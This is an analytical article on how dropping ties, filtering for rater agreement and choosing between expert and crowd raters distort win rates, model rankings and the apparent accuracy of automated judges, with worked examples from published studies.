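Dropping ties is safer than requiring agreement because it always increases the lead but never reverses it. It divides the lead by the share of votes that were not ties. If A has 40% wins, 30% ties and 30% losses against B, dropping ties increases A's lead from 10 points to 10 / 0.70, or about 14 points. A's win rate rises from 55%, with ties counted as half wins, to 57%.

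Dropping ties can change which of two opponents looks stronger. Suppose A has 30% wins, 60% ties and 10% losses against one opponent, and 60% wins, 10% ties and 30% losses against another. If ties count as half wins, A scores 60% against the first and 65% against the second, so the first looks stronger. If ties are dropped, A scores 75% and 67%, so the second looks stronger.

Removing items with balanced votes is equally safe, because they add equally to both sides. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each response and discards pairs whose totals are even. With three raters and a tie option, a strict-majority rule also removes only balanced items, because three votes without a majority must be one each for A, B and tie.

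With five raters, an item can lack a majority even when one response has more votes than the other. For example, two raters might choose A, two call a tie and one choose B. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) records 2–2–1 splits as ties, which in this case hides A's small lead but keeps the item in the study. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), in which law students and graduate researchers compared AI-generated questions from judges, also treats opposing votes as a tie instead of dropping the item. It reports one win rate that gives partial credit for ties and another that counts only outright wins. The two rates differed little, and the order of the models hardly changed.

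Dropping individual tie votes also changes how much weight each rater has. Among the art experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the share of each expert's votes that were ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Dropping ties would therefore remove about a quarter of one expert's votes and none of another's.

Even a few ties can matter when results are close. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares AI models with people who answered questions about images under four viewing conditions. Its votes record whether an answer was correct, not which answer a rater preferred, but ties create the same problem. For 233 of the 3,840 combinations of question and viewing condition (6.1%), exactly half of the human answers were correct. The paper counts these ties as correct. Dropping them changed which condition three of the models matched best, and the number of models that best matched one particular condition fell from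 eight to five.

### Fewer items and a different mix of prompts

A win rate calculated only from majority-agreed items often looks more decisive than the full result but is weaker evidence. Suppose five raters judge each of 500 items and, on each item, 55% of people prefer A.

| Measure | Expected result | Standard error | Lead over 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, 2,500 votes | 55% | 1.0 points | 5.0 |
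| Majority win rate, 500 items | 59% | 2.2 points | 4.2 |
| Filtered win rate, about 34 unanimous items | 73% | 7.6 points | 3.1 |

The filter more than quadruples A's apparent lead, from 5 points to 23. But the standard error grows by a larger factor, because the filter discards 93% of the items.

In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026), two people compared 350 pairs of simple pictures that language models had drawn by writing code. For each pair, they could pick a winner or say that both pictures or neither matched the request. The researchers kept only the 247 pairs on which both people gave the same answer. Of these, 121 were ties, so only 126 of the original 350 pairs had an agreed winner.

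Of the 60 pairs comparing a larger model with a smaller one, only 21 had an agreed winner. The larger model won 76.2% of these, with a 95% confidence interval from 52.8% to 91.8%. In the comparison of pictures of single objects with more complex compositions, only 7 of 35 pairs remained. The single objects won 28.6% of these, with an interval from 3.7% to 71.0%. Nedungadi and colleagues say both comparisons are underpowered because of the agreement rule. Across the whole study, however, slightly more pairs were excluded because raters agreed on a tie (121) than because they disagreed (103).

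Majority labels can also make a small difference look like a finding, even when no items are dropped for disagreement. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, asked five people whether each AI-written story was biased. On the 20 prompts with complete ratings, the majority found bias in three stories from each of two existing systems and in two from the new system. The paper reports bias rates of 15%, 15% and 10% and describes the new system's rate as the lowest, but the difference is one story. The share of "yes" votes among the 100 cast for each system would have shown whether the smaller differences within panels also favoured the new system.

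Filtering also changes which prompts the win rate covers. Zhang and colleagues collected examples of disagreement, including the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", for which one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Another user asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". People bring requests like these to chatbots, and raters can reasonably disagree about the best answer. Without them, a win rate gives less information about how systems handle matters of taste, incomplete questions and requests they might refuse.

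Keeping only unanimous pairs may change the mix of subjects only modestly. In the research-report study by Lv and colleagues, this filter would remove 42% of the pairs. Their kappas by subject imply that it would keep about 63% of the law pairs and 51% of the arts pairs. If the two subjects started with equal numbers of pairs, law would make up 55% of the pairs retained from the two. The change within each subject could matter more, because the filter is more likely to keep pairs with an obvious difference in quality.

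### Published results with and without the filter

Published studies of model outputs rarely seem to report a win rate both for all items and for majority-agreed items alone. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report both in *AVC-Reward*, for generated videos with sound. They compared their own version of the video generator LTX-2 with the original model and with OmniNFT, a version that other researchers had trained. For each of 100 prompts from three benchmarks, three annotators saw one anonymous clip from each system. They chose the clip whose sound best matched the picture and the clip with the best overall quality. They could also choose two clips or call a tie, and each win rate leaves out answers that don't separate the two systems being compared.

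The researchers then repeated the analysis on the prompts where all three annotators gave the same answer. The last column of the table shows the win rate to expect on these prompts if people's preferences were the same on every prompt. It comes from applying the odds formula to the average of the full results, weighted by the number of prompts in each benchmark.

| Opponent and question | All prompts, range over three benchmarks | Unanimous prompts | Expected from the odds formula |
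|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNFT, sound match | 63.5–73.1% | 90.0% | 91% |
| OmniNFT, overall quality | 57.7–72.2% | 75.0% | 86% |
| LTX-2, sound match | 65.5–72.3% | 72.7% | 93% |
| LTX-2, overall quality | 64.5–70.0% | 69.2% | 90% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that their system's advantage "becomes clearer on the high-agreement subset". On sound match, its win rate over OmniNFT rises sharply to 90% in that subset, but filtering for agreement would produce almost exactly that rise even if no prompt had a clearer winner than any other. The 90% is therefore not additional evidence that the system is better.

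Against LTX-2, the filter hardly changed the win rate. Both filtered figures are far below what the formula predicts, which suggests that preferences varied between prompts and that the original model clearly won some of them. An average of about 70% over all prompts would hide this, so results for the unanimous prompts can be informative alongside the full results.

The samples are too small for a firm conclusion. The paper doesn't give the size of the unanimous subset, but the percentages for sound match are consistent with 13 prompts with an agreed winner, or a multiple of 13. With 13 prompts, 90.0% would be nine wins and one loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to nearly 100%. The 72.7% would be eight wins and three losses, with an interval from 39% to 94%, which just includes the predicted 93%.

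### Data sets that already include a filter

Readers can't compare full and filtered results if the publisher removes contested items before releasing the data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes several steps that filtered out disagreement. If the first three helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, two more people scored it, and the researchers kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most. Their contractor also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then left out about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, the project excluded about half of all annotations.

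Quadratic-weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at the start, 0.706 after the improvements to data collection and 0.791 after the final filter. Some of the first increase probably reflects better work, since the researchers also clarified the instructions. But keeping the three most similar votes raises agreement even if the raters are guessing. In a forced choice between two outputs, any five votes include at least three identical ones, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if all five votes were random.

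The released HelpSteer2 data is therefore a filtered sample. This affects anyone who uses it to compare the models that wrote the responses or to estimate how often people disagree, unless they restore the missing annotations, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied a similar filter to direct comparisons. Raters judged one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and the researchers coded these choices from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. For each item, they kept the three closest votes and removed the item if these still differed by more than two points. They reasoned that such disagreement meant the task was too subjective or raters had missed something important. Weighted kappa in the released data is 0.890, which they attribute partly to this filtering.

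Under that rule, an item with votes for opposite responses can stay only if all three retained votes are "slightly better", because any stronger vote would make the difference too large. The average of these three votes rounds to 0, which the researchers record as a tie. They release these ties but exclude them when training reward models, which learn to score outputs from human preferences. Together, the two steps limit the reward models' training data to items on which all three retained votes favour the same response.

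## What disagreement and filtering do to rankings of several systems

Raters can disagree on a large share of items and still produce the same ranking of systems, because their disagreements often cancel out when averaged. The ranking is more likely to hold when the systems' scores are far apart and the disagreements don't favour some systems over others, but removing contested items can change both of these conditions.

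### How votes become a ranking

The simplest way to rank systems is to average each system's results over all its comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win. This is fair only if the systems face similar opponents. If they don't, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score θ and assumes that system i beats system j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed votes most likely, so they allow for the strength of each system's opponents.

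The basic model does not allow for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win plus one loss. A tie therefore pulls the two models' scores together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes the same effect in rating systems that update after every vote, where a draw takes points from the higher-rated model and gives them to the lower-rated one. Dropping ties removes this effect.

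Suppose a second group of raters gives the opposite majority label on 10% of a system's items. The system's win rate stays the same if it gains as many wins as it loses, and falls by 10 points if every reversal goes against it. Two systems swap ranks only if the reversals raise the lower system's win rate, relative to the other's, by more than the original gap between them.

Such reversals do not always cancel. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers and professional translators scored ten sets of translations, including human ones, on the same scale from 0 to 6. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs of systems that both put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. Calculated from the published averages, tau between the two groups' rankings is 0.87 for English–German but only 0.22 for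 Chinese–English. The Chinese–English system that crowd workers ranked first was ranked seventh by the professionals.

The Chinese–English translations were much closer in quality, with the professionals' average scores spanning 0.45 points, compared with 1.84 for English–German. But small gaps explain only part of the disagreement between the two groups. The professionals ranked all the human translations above all the machine translations in both language pairs, while the crowd workers did so in neither. Averaging over more items would not remove a consistent difference like this.

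### How a filter can change the order

If the probability that a rater prefers one system to another is the same on every item, keeping only the items on which all three raters agree cubes the odds of one system beating the other. The difference between two Bradley–Terry scores is the logarithm of these odds, so the filter triples every gap between scores and leaves the order unchanged.

When preferences vary between items, the order can change. In this example, three raters compare systems A and C with the same opponent:

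| System | Share who prefer it to the opponent | Vote share | Win rate on unanimous items | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every item | 60% | 77% | 28% |
| C | 90% on half of the items, 35% on the rest | 62.5% | 74% | 52% |

C ranks above A when all votes are counted, but below A on the unanimous items. The filter also keeps nearly twice as many items for C as for A, so the two filtered win rates cover different sets of prompts. When a study compares every pair of systems, filtering usually removes the most comparisons from pairs that are close in quality, whose order is most in doubt.

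The top of a ranking can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. On Chatbot Arena, dropping two of 57,477 votes changed the top model. In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with expert votes, the top model changed only after they dropped 92 of 3,355 votes.

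These are worst cases. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that up to 30 randomly chosen changes barely affected Kendall's tau, which is unsurprising in data sets with thousands of votes. A majority filter can remove a far larger share of the data, and the votes it removes are neither a random sample nor the most damaging ones.

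### Expert and crowd labels on the same items

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested whether the choice of raters changes a ranking. It used 10,461 items from MultiPref, one of the data sets that Zhang and colleagues examined, with responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each item. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within a group do not vary.

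When the two raters in a group disagree, the group has no majority label. Jha therefore based the main analysis on the 2,885 items (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' label on 23.6% of these items, including cases where only one group called a tie. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Both sets of labels still ranked the six models in the same order.

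MT-Bench gave a similar result. Its creators and recruited experts both judged 292 items, and neither group was split internally on 246 of them. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of those 246 items and picked different winners on 8.5%, but they again ranked the six models identically.

Jha also analysed all 10,461 MultiPref items, using several rules for cases where the two votes in a group differed. A rule written as "A, B, tie" assigns the item whichever of the two votes comes first in that list.

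| Rule for a split group | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Kendall's tau between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, tie (used for the main ranking) | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| Keep only items with no split in either group | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| B, tie, A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| A, tie, B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 |

The share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% on the same votes. The 2.5% and 9.2% figures count the same items, about 265, and differ only because the first is a share of 10,461 items and the second a share of 2,885. The counts match because, when every split is treated as a tie, a group has a winner only if both its raters chose it.

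The last rule in the table changed the ranks of four of the six models. Jha attributes this to a skew in the data, in which B won 1.78 times as often as A. If every model had appeared equally often as A and as B, a rule that favours A would have helped and hurt each model about equally often. The change therefore suggests that some models appeared more often on one side than the other.

Each tau in the table compares experts with crowd workers under a single rule. It doesn't compare the filtered ranking with the full one, so these results don't show whether the filter itself would reorder the models.

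Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because the filter keeps the easier items, and the groups would probably reverse each other more often on the contested ones. However, this doesn't make 9.2% a minimum for how often experts and crowd workers have different preferences. Two pairs of raters from a single population would also reverse each other sometimes. If 80% of people prefer the same output and nobody calls a tie, a pair is unanimous for the favourite 64% of the time and for the other output 4% of the time. When two such pairs are both unanimous, they choose opposite winners in

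2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%

of cases, which is more than Jha found between experts and crowd workers. Comparing single votes within and between the groups, as cross-kappa does, would give a better test, but the paper doesn't report this.

### How often a larger ranking would change

Jha warns that six models keeping the same order under expert and crowd labels is weak evidence that the ranking is stable. Switching from expert to crowd labels moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance of swapping, and models 4.3 points apart have a 5%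 chance. One pair among the six was 0.8 points apart and happened not to swap.

Jha extended the calculation to larger rankings by spreading the models evenly over the same 20-point range of win rates. Ten models would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have just under a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is then about 1 − 0.801⁹ = 0.86.

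| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 0.86 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the same assumptions to every pair of models. With 20 models, the order would almost certainly change, but most changes would be between close neighbours, and the two rankings would still look much alike.

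The estimated chance of a swap depends on the assumption that models are evenly spaced. Jha points out that models on real leaderboards often cluster more tightly, which would make swaps more likely. But a larger leaderboard may also include much weaker or stronger models, which would widen the range and make swaps less likely than the table shows.

Jha supports the calculation with a bootstrap that resampled the MultiPref items. The order changed in 28.2% of the samples, almost exactly the formula's 28.1%, but this match is probably a coincidence. The 28.1% assumes six evenly spaced models, while the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 60%, and the closest pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping. The bootstrap gives a lower figure because it keeps the same raters and starts from data in which the two orders already matched.

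Chance also explains some of the 1.9-point standard deviation. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, and random differences between labels at the rate Jha observed would shift its win rate by about 1 point. The rest could come from a real difference between experts and crowd workers, or from the habits of individual raters who judged many items.

### The quality gap and the automated judges

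In Jha's data, the gap in quality between the two models made little difference to how often experts and crowd workers disagreed. Their labels differed on 48.1% of items in the third with the closest models, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third with the widest gaps. By contrast, Hwang and colleagues found that individual experts agreed with each other much more often when comparing the best system with the worst than when comparing the two best.

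The two results may be compatible. The six MultiPref models spanned only about 20 points in average win rate, so even the widest gaps were moderate. If 65% of people prefer one model on every item, two raters agree 54.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% for equal models. The tie rule may also have weakened any link with quality. Jha's three percentages average 49.9%, close to the 49.8% in the table for the rule "A, tie, B" and well above the 44.9% for the rule behind the main ranking. If Jha used "A, tie, B" here, an arbitrary rule decided many of the labels.

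Jha also compared the two groups with three automated judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. Each judged 2,500 MultiPref items twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. On the items where its verdict was the same both times, each judge agreed more with the crowd workers' majority labels than with the experts'.

| Judge | Agreement with crowd workers | Agreement with experts | Difference (95% interval) | Winner reversed when the order changed |
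|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) | 23.7% |

Over all items, the differences were smaller (2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points), and two of the three intervals included zero. The direction is consistent, but the size depends on how the analysis treats items where the judge's verdicts were contradictory.

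The cause is unknown. Jha first suspected that noise in the judges' answers was masking a larger effect, but withdrew this explanation because the more consistent judges showed a smaller difference. Another possible explanation is that developers train such models mainly on crowd workers' votes, but Jha could not check this. The groups may also have called ties at different rates, which would favour the group whose rate was closer to the judge's.

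### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

Majority labels give every rater equal weight. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, instead propose a method that estimates how reliable each rater is and gives partial credit for uncertain items. The method assumes that each response has a true but unobserved quality level, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. For each rater, it estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each answer at each true level.

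The method starts from the majority labels. It uses the current confusion matrices to calculate the probability of each quality level for every response, then uses those probabilities to update the matrices, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Each response then receives its expected credit, with 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

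For example, suppose a response is either correct or incorrect, with equal probability beforehand. A rater who is right 90% of the time calls it correct, and two who are right 60% of the time call it incorrect. The majority label is "incorrect", which earns no credit. The probability that the response is correct is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.80

so it receives a credit of 0.80.

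This approach suits questions with a right answer better than questions of taste. It has no known correct answers to check against, so it scores raters largely by how well their answers fit with everyone else's. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could obscure genuine minority views.

They define the stability of a ranking method as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all raters and the ranking from a random subset of them. This measures consistency but not accuracy, since a method that always ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. The results for real data instead use the standard deviation of a system's rank across subsets, where lower is more stable.

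| Data set | What raters judged | Responses | Raters | Majority labels | *STABLEVAL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | chatbot answers | 960 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | abuse in chatbot conversations | 2,894 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | factual accuracy of summaries | 953 | 169 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | medical summaries | 39 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

The new method was more stable than majority labels on MT-Bench, equally stable on two other data sets and less stable on the smallest. The improvement on MT-Bench was only 0.06 of a rank, and both methods put the six models in the same order when they used all the votes. In simulations where 40% of the raters were adversarial, majority labels still ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.8% for the new method.

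The MT-Bench result also depends on how the researchers converted the votes. Each of the 3,355 votes compared two answers, and the researchers labelled the winner correct and the loser incorrect, or both partly correct for a tie. An answer that beats a weak opponent and loses to a strong one therefore gets conflicting labels, even if every rater agreed on both comparisons. The reported agreement of 53% reflects both disagreement between raters and differences between opponents.

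The paper compares the method with majority labels and with an older method that also estimates each rater's reliability but assigns one label per response. It doesn't test the plain average of all votes, which also keeps the vote margin on each item and needs no model of the raters.

Bonagiri and colleagues also argue that majority labels are inherently unstable. Their first proposition is that if a single vote decides the majority label of even one item, the expected tau must be below 1. As stated, this is wrong. Suppose system A has 90 correct responses out of 100 and system B has 10, and raters split 2–1 on one of A's correct responses but agree on everything else. Removing a rater can lower A's count by at most one, so A stays far ahead. Their proof sketch includes the missing condition, that the gaps between scores must be "sufficiently small".

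In QAGS, three raters judged each response and were unanimous on 65.6%, so about 328 majority labels depended on a single vote. The ranking by majority label still never changed in the tests, because the two systems' scores, 0.744 and 0.485, were far apart. On MT-Bench, by contrast, GPT-4 scored 0.791 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.781 over 160 responses each, a gap of 1.6 responses. GPT-4 would fall behind if two of its labels changed from correct to incorrect.

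### Other changes of raters and tie rules

The order of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also depends on how ties are scored. Bonagiri and colleagues scored the MT-Bench votes in six ways. GPT-4 came first in five of them, but GPT-3.5 came first when ties counted as wins. The other four models kept their places. The tie rule, like a change of raters, is therefore most likely to matter for closely ranked models. Counting strong and slight preferences differently may matter less. *Command A* reports that its ranking of models stayed the same when votes were scored on the full five-point scale instead of as wins, ties and losses.

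How researchers assign raters to items also affects how stable rankings are. Riley and colleagues measured the probability that every statistically significant difference in one study would have the same direction if the study were repeated. For English–German translations, this probability roughly doubled when the same rater judged all systems' outputs for a document. A lenient rater then raises every system's score, whereas random assignment may by chance give one system more of the lenient raters.

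Larger panels make rankings more stable, but the number of raters needed is easy to misread. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, looked for the number of raters at which the ranking had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from all the data. It took about 200 raters with five systems but only about 100 with seven. This may be partly because swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven, so only the larger ranking can still meet the threshold after one such swap.

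Leaving out one rater at a time is a much milder test than recruiting a different group. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters preferred the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and this figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when any one rater was removed. Differences between groups can be larger. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Participants aged 55 and over also called ties more often (12.5%) than those under 35 (9.7%).

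Small groups of raters can produce large shifts in rank by chance alone. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), model scores were broadly consistent across raters aged 25 to 64, and the largest differences appeared in groups with fewer than 200 votes. To check whether age changes a ranking, researchers can split the raters into random groups of the same sizes as the age groups and measure how far the ranks move.

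## How filtering changes the measured accuracy of automated judges

Keeping only majority-agreed items usually raises the share of human labels that an automated judge matches, even though the judge hasn't changed. It also makes the judge look worse than the human raters, because they agree perfectly on unanimous items by definition. On contested items the bias is reversed, and even random guesses can seem to outperform the human raters.

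### A judge that always picks the more popular output

Suppose a judge always picks the output that most people prefer. On half of the items, 90% of people prefer that output, and on the other half only 55% do. The judge therefore matches a randomly chosen rater

(0.90 + 0.55) / 2 = 72.5%

of the time. It matches the majority label of three raters 77% of the time, because a majority picks the more popular output more often than one person does. If researchers keep only the items on which all three raters agree, the figure rises to 91%. This filter keeps 73% of the clear items but only 26% of the close ones. On the close items that remain, the panel chose the more popular output 65% of the time, compared with 57% before filtering.

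Even the best possible judge would match only 72.5% of individual votes on these items, on average. Researchers can't observe the preference probabilities, so they compare the judge with human raters instead, and the result depends on how they score the raters.

| Items | Share of items | Two raters on the same panel agree | A new rater matches the majority label | The judge matches the majority label |
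|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 66% | 69% | 77% |
| Unanimous | 49% | 100% | 80% | 91% |
| Split 2–1 | 51% | 33% | 59% | 64% |

The judge does better than a new rater in every row. But compared with agreement inside the panel, it looks much better than humans on the split items and worse on the unanimous ones. Agreement inside the panel is 33% on split items and 100% on unanimous ones simply because of how the panels split, so these figures don't measure the raters' ability.

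Researchers sometimes measure human performance as the share of raters who match their own panel's majority label. In this example that share is 83%, higher than the same perfect judge's 77%, because each rater's vote helped to decide the label. The judge would therefore seem to fall short of human performance.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

An automated judge can score above the level of agreement between humans without being better than people at recognising good answers. Many papers nevertheless treat that level as the highest score a judge can reach. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes good judges as being at or above this "ceiling" in subjective tasks. It cites an influential result from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, which it describes as showing that GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual raters did.

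On an item where a share p of people prefer output A, the best possible judge matches a random rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher. For a study with raw agreement R, the best possible judge matches individual votes at a rate between

R and [1 + √(2R − 1)] / 2

The lower limit applies if each item either gets a unanimous choice or splits the population evenly, and the upper limit applies if people split in the same proportion on every item. In the research-report study by Lv and colleagues, raw agreement was 71.4%, so the best possible judge would match a single expert between 71% and 83% of the time. The limit is higher against majority labels and rises with the size of the panel.

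In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118, but the automated judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. If every pair of arguments had split people in the same proportion, a perfect judge would have matched one person 67% of the time and the majority of five people 80% of the time. The judge could therefore have reached 72.0% without superhuman ability. The published percentages are consistent with only 50 pairs of arguments, in which case the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 72.0% would be about 58% to 84%.

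The paper also left out each person in turn and compared that person with the judge. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the left-out person did. This comparison is fairer because both are measured against the same votes. But ties count in the judge's favour, so a judge only as good as the person left out would still match or beat them more than half of the time.

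Averaging raters' scores raises a judge's measured agreement with humans, as taking a majority does. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people who scored answers to questions about culture. For answer quality, the average correlation was 0.418 between a judge and one person and 0.474 between two people, so the judges reached 88% of the human level. If all three people's scores had a similar spread, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.52 between a judge and the mean human score. Comparing 0.52 with 0.474 would lead to the wrong conclusion that the judges had overtaken the humans.

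Ties can also distort the comparison. In the earlier example with 200 items and two raters, 20% of the votes were ties, so a judge that always picks a winner could match at most 80% of them. If researchers drop every item with a tie, the judge's failure to recognise close cases no longer lowers its score.

### Judges on contested and agreed items

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, grouped items by how strongly the human raters agreed and tested judges within each group. One of their data sets was MNLI, in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the following results, the judge is Claude 3 Sonnet, and the human percentages are the share of raters who matched their own panel's majority label.

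| Share of raters behind the majority label | Share of items | Alpha, humans with each other | Alpha, judge with majority label | Humans who match the label | Judge matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 88% | 82% |
| 100% | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% | 89% |
| 80% | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 80% | 78% |
| Below 80% | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 60% | 61% |

When measured by alpha, the judge does as well as the humans overall, much better on contested items, and worse on unanimous ones. The percentages show no such advantage on contested items. The results differ because alpha compares the humans with one another, while the percentages compare them with a label they helped to choose.

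Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create an illusion that judges approximate the human majority. They argue that if judges really did so, the gap between judge and humans would disappear on unanimous items. That standard is too strict, because the judge in the first example matched only 91% of the unanimous labels even though it always chose the option that most people prefer.

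A fairer comparison holds out one human at a time and uses the items on which the other four agree. The published shares are enough for an estimate. Each unanimous item gives five held-out votes that match the other four, and each 4–1 item gives one that doesn't. A held-out human therefore matches the others

5 × 0.58 / (5 × 0.58 + 0.25) = 92%

of the time, while the judge scores about 88% on the same basis. The judge is still behind, but by four percentage points rather than the 11 in the table. On SNLI, a similar data set, the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 11. The agreed items do expose a weakness in the judge, but the unadjusted comparison exaggerates it.

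Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a judge that answers at random. When there are two options and two human raters disagree, a random answer always matches one of them. The random judge therefore agrees with any given rater half of the time, while the humans' agreement with each other is 0%, so the judge appears to outperform humans on these items even though it ignores their content. On items where the two humans agree, they score 100% and the random judge still scores 50%.

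The study includes 126 preference comparisons from MT-Bench with at least three votes each, covering three pairs of models. Raters could call a tie. The published percentages imply that GPT-4, as the judge, matched the majority label on 40 of the 51 unanimous items (78%). On items where 60% to just under 80% of raters agreed, it matched 39 of 59 (66%). The match rate was higher on the unanimous items, as the calculation at the start of this section predicts, though the samples are small.

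Chance-corrected scores on filtered subsets can be misleading. For the pair Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, the judge matched 22 of the 26 unanimous labels (85%), but alpha was −0.05. Almost all of those labels favoured GPT-3.5, so this is another case of the kappa paradox.

Filtering can change which judge gives the more accurate win rate. In the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the human majority chose GPT-4 on 53% of all 38 items. GPT-4 as the judge chose its own answers on 74%, while Claude 3 Sonnet chose GPT-4's on 45%, so Claude came closer to the human result. On the 11 unanimous items, humans chose GPT-4 82% of the time, the GPT-4 judge 91% and Claude 64%, so the GPT-4 judge came closer. Eleven items are too few to establish which judge is better.

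A judge can also score well across all items but poorly on those where raters agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. One classification had four options for what happens to the chatbot's original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans, which suggests that the judge was about as good as a person. But on items where the two humans agreed, the judge chose their answer only 44.9% of the time.

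This is the reverse of the usual pattern. Percentage agreement can't be lower than a positive kappa, so the judge must have matched the human on at least 52% of the sample that gave the kappa of 0.52, a higher rate than on the agreed items. If the samples are comparable, the judge probably applies the finer distinctions differently from both humans. Reducing the four options to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim raised the match on agreed items to 85.2%.

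### Three ways to compare a judge with humans

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much of an automated judge's apparent advantage remains when the judge is compared with a fair human baseline. They reanalysed three studies in which people rated single pieces of work by software developers on a five-point scale. Although these raters did not choose between two outputs, the problems with the baseline are the same.

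| What people rated | Items | Raters per item | Original study's best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of computer code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages, which describe changes to code | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

He and colleagues measured agreement with the version of Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales and calculated three gaps between humans and judge:

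raw gap = agreement among individual humans − judge's agreement with the median human score

matched gap = a held-out human's agreement with the median of the others − judge's agreement with the median human score

pairwise gap = average agreement between two humans − average agreement between the judge and one human

A positive gap means the humans outperform the judge. The raw gap, which many studies use, is unfair to the humans because it compares them with one another's noisy individual scores but compares the judge with more stable pooled scores. The matched gap compares both with pooled scores, leaving out each human in turn. The pairwise gap uses no pooling and treats the judge as one more rater.

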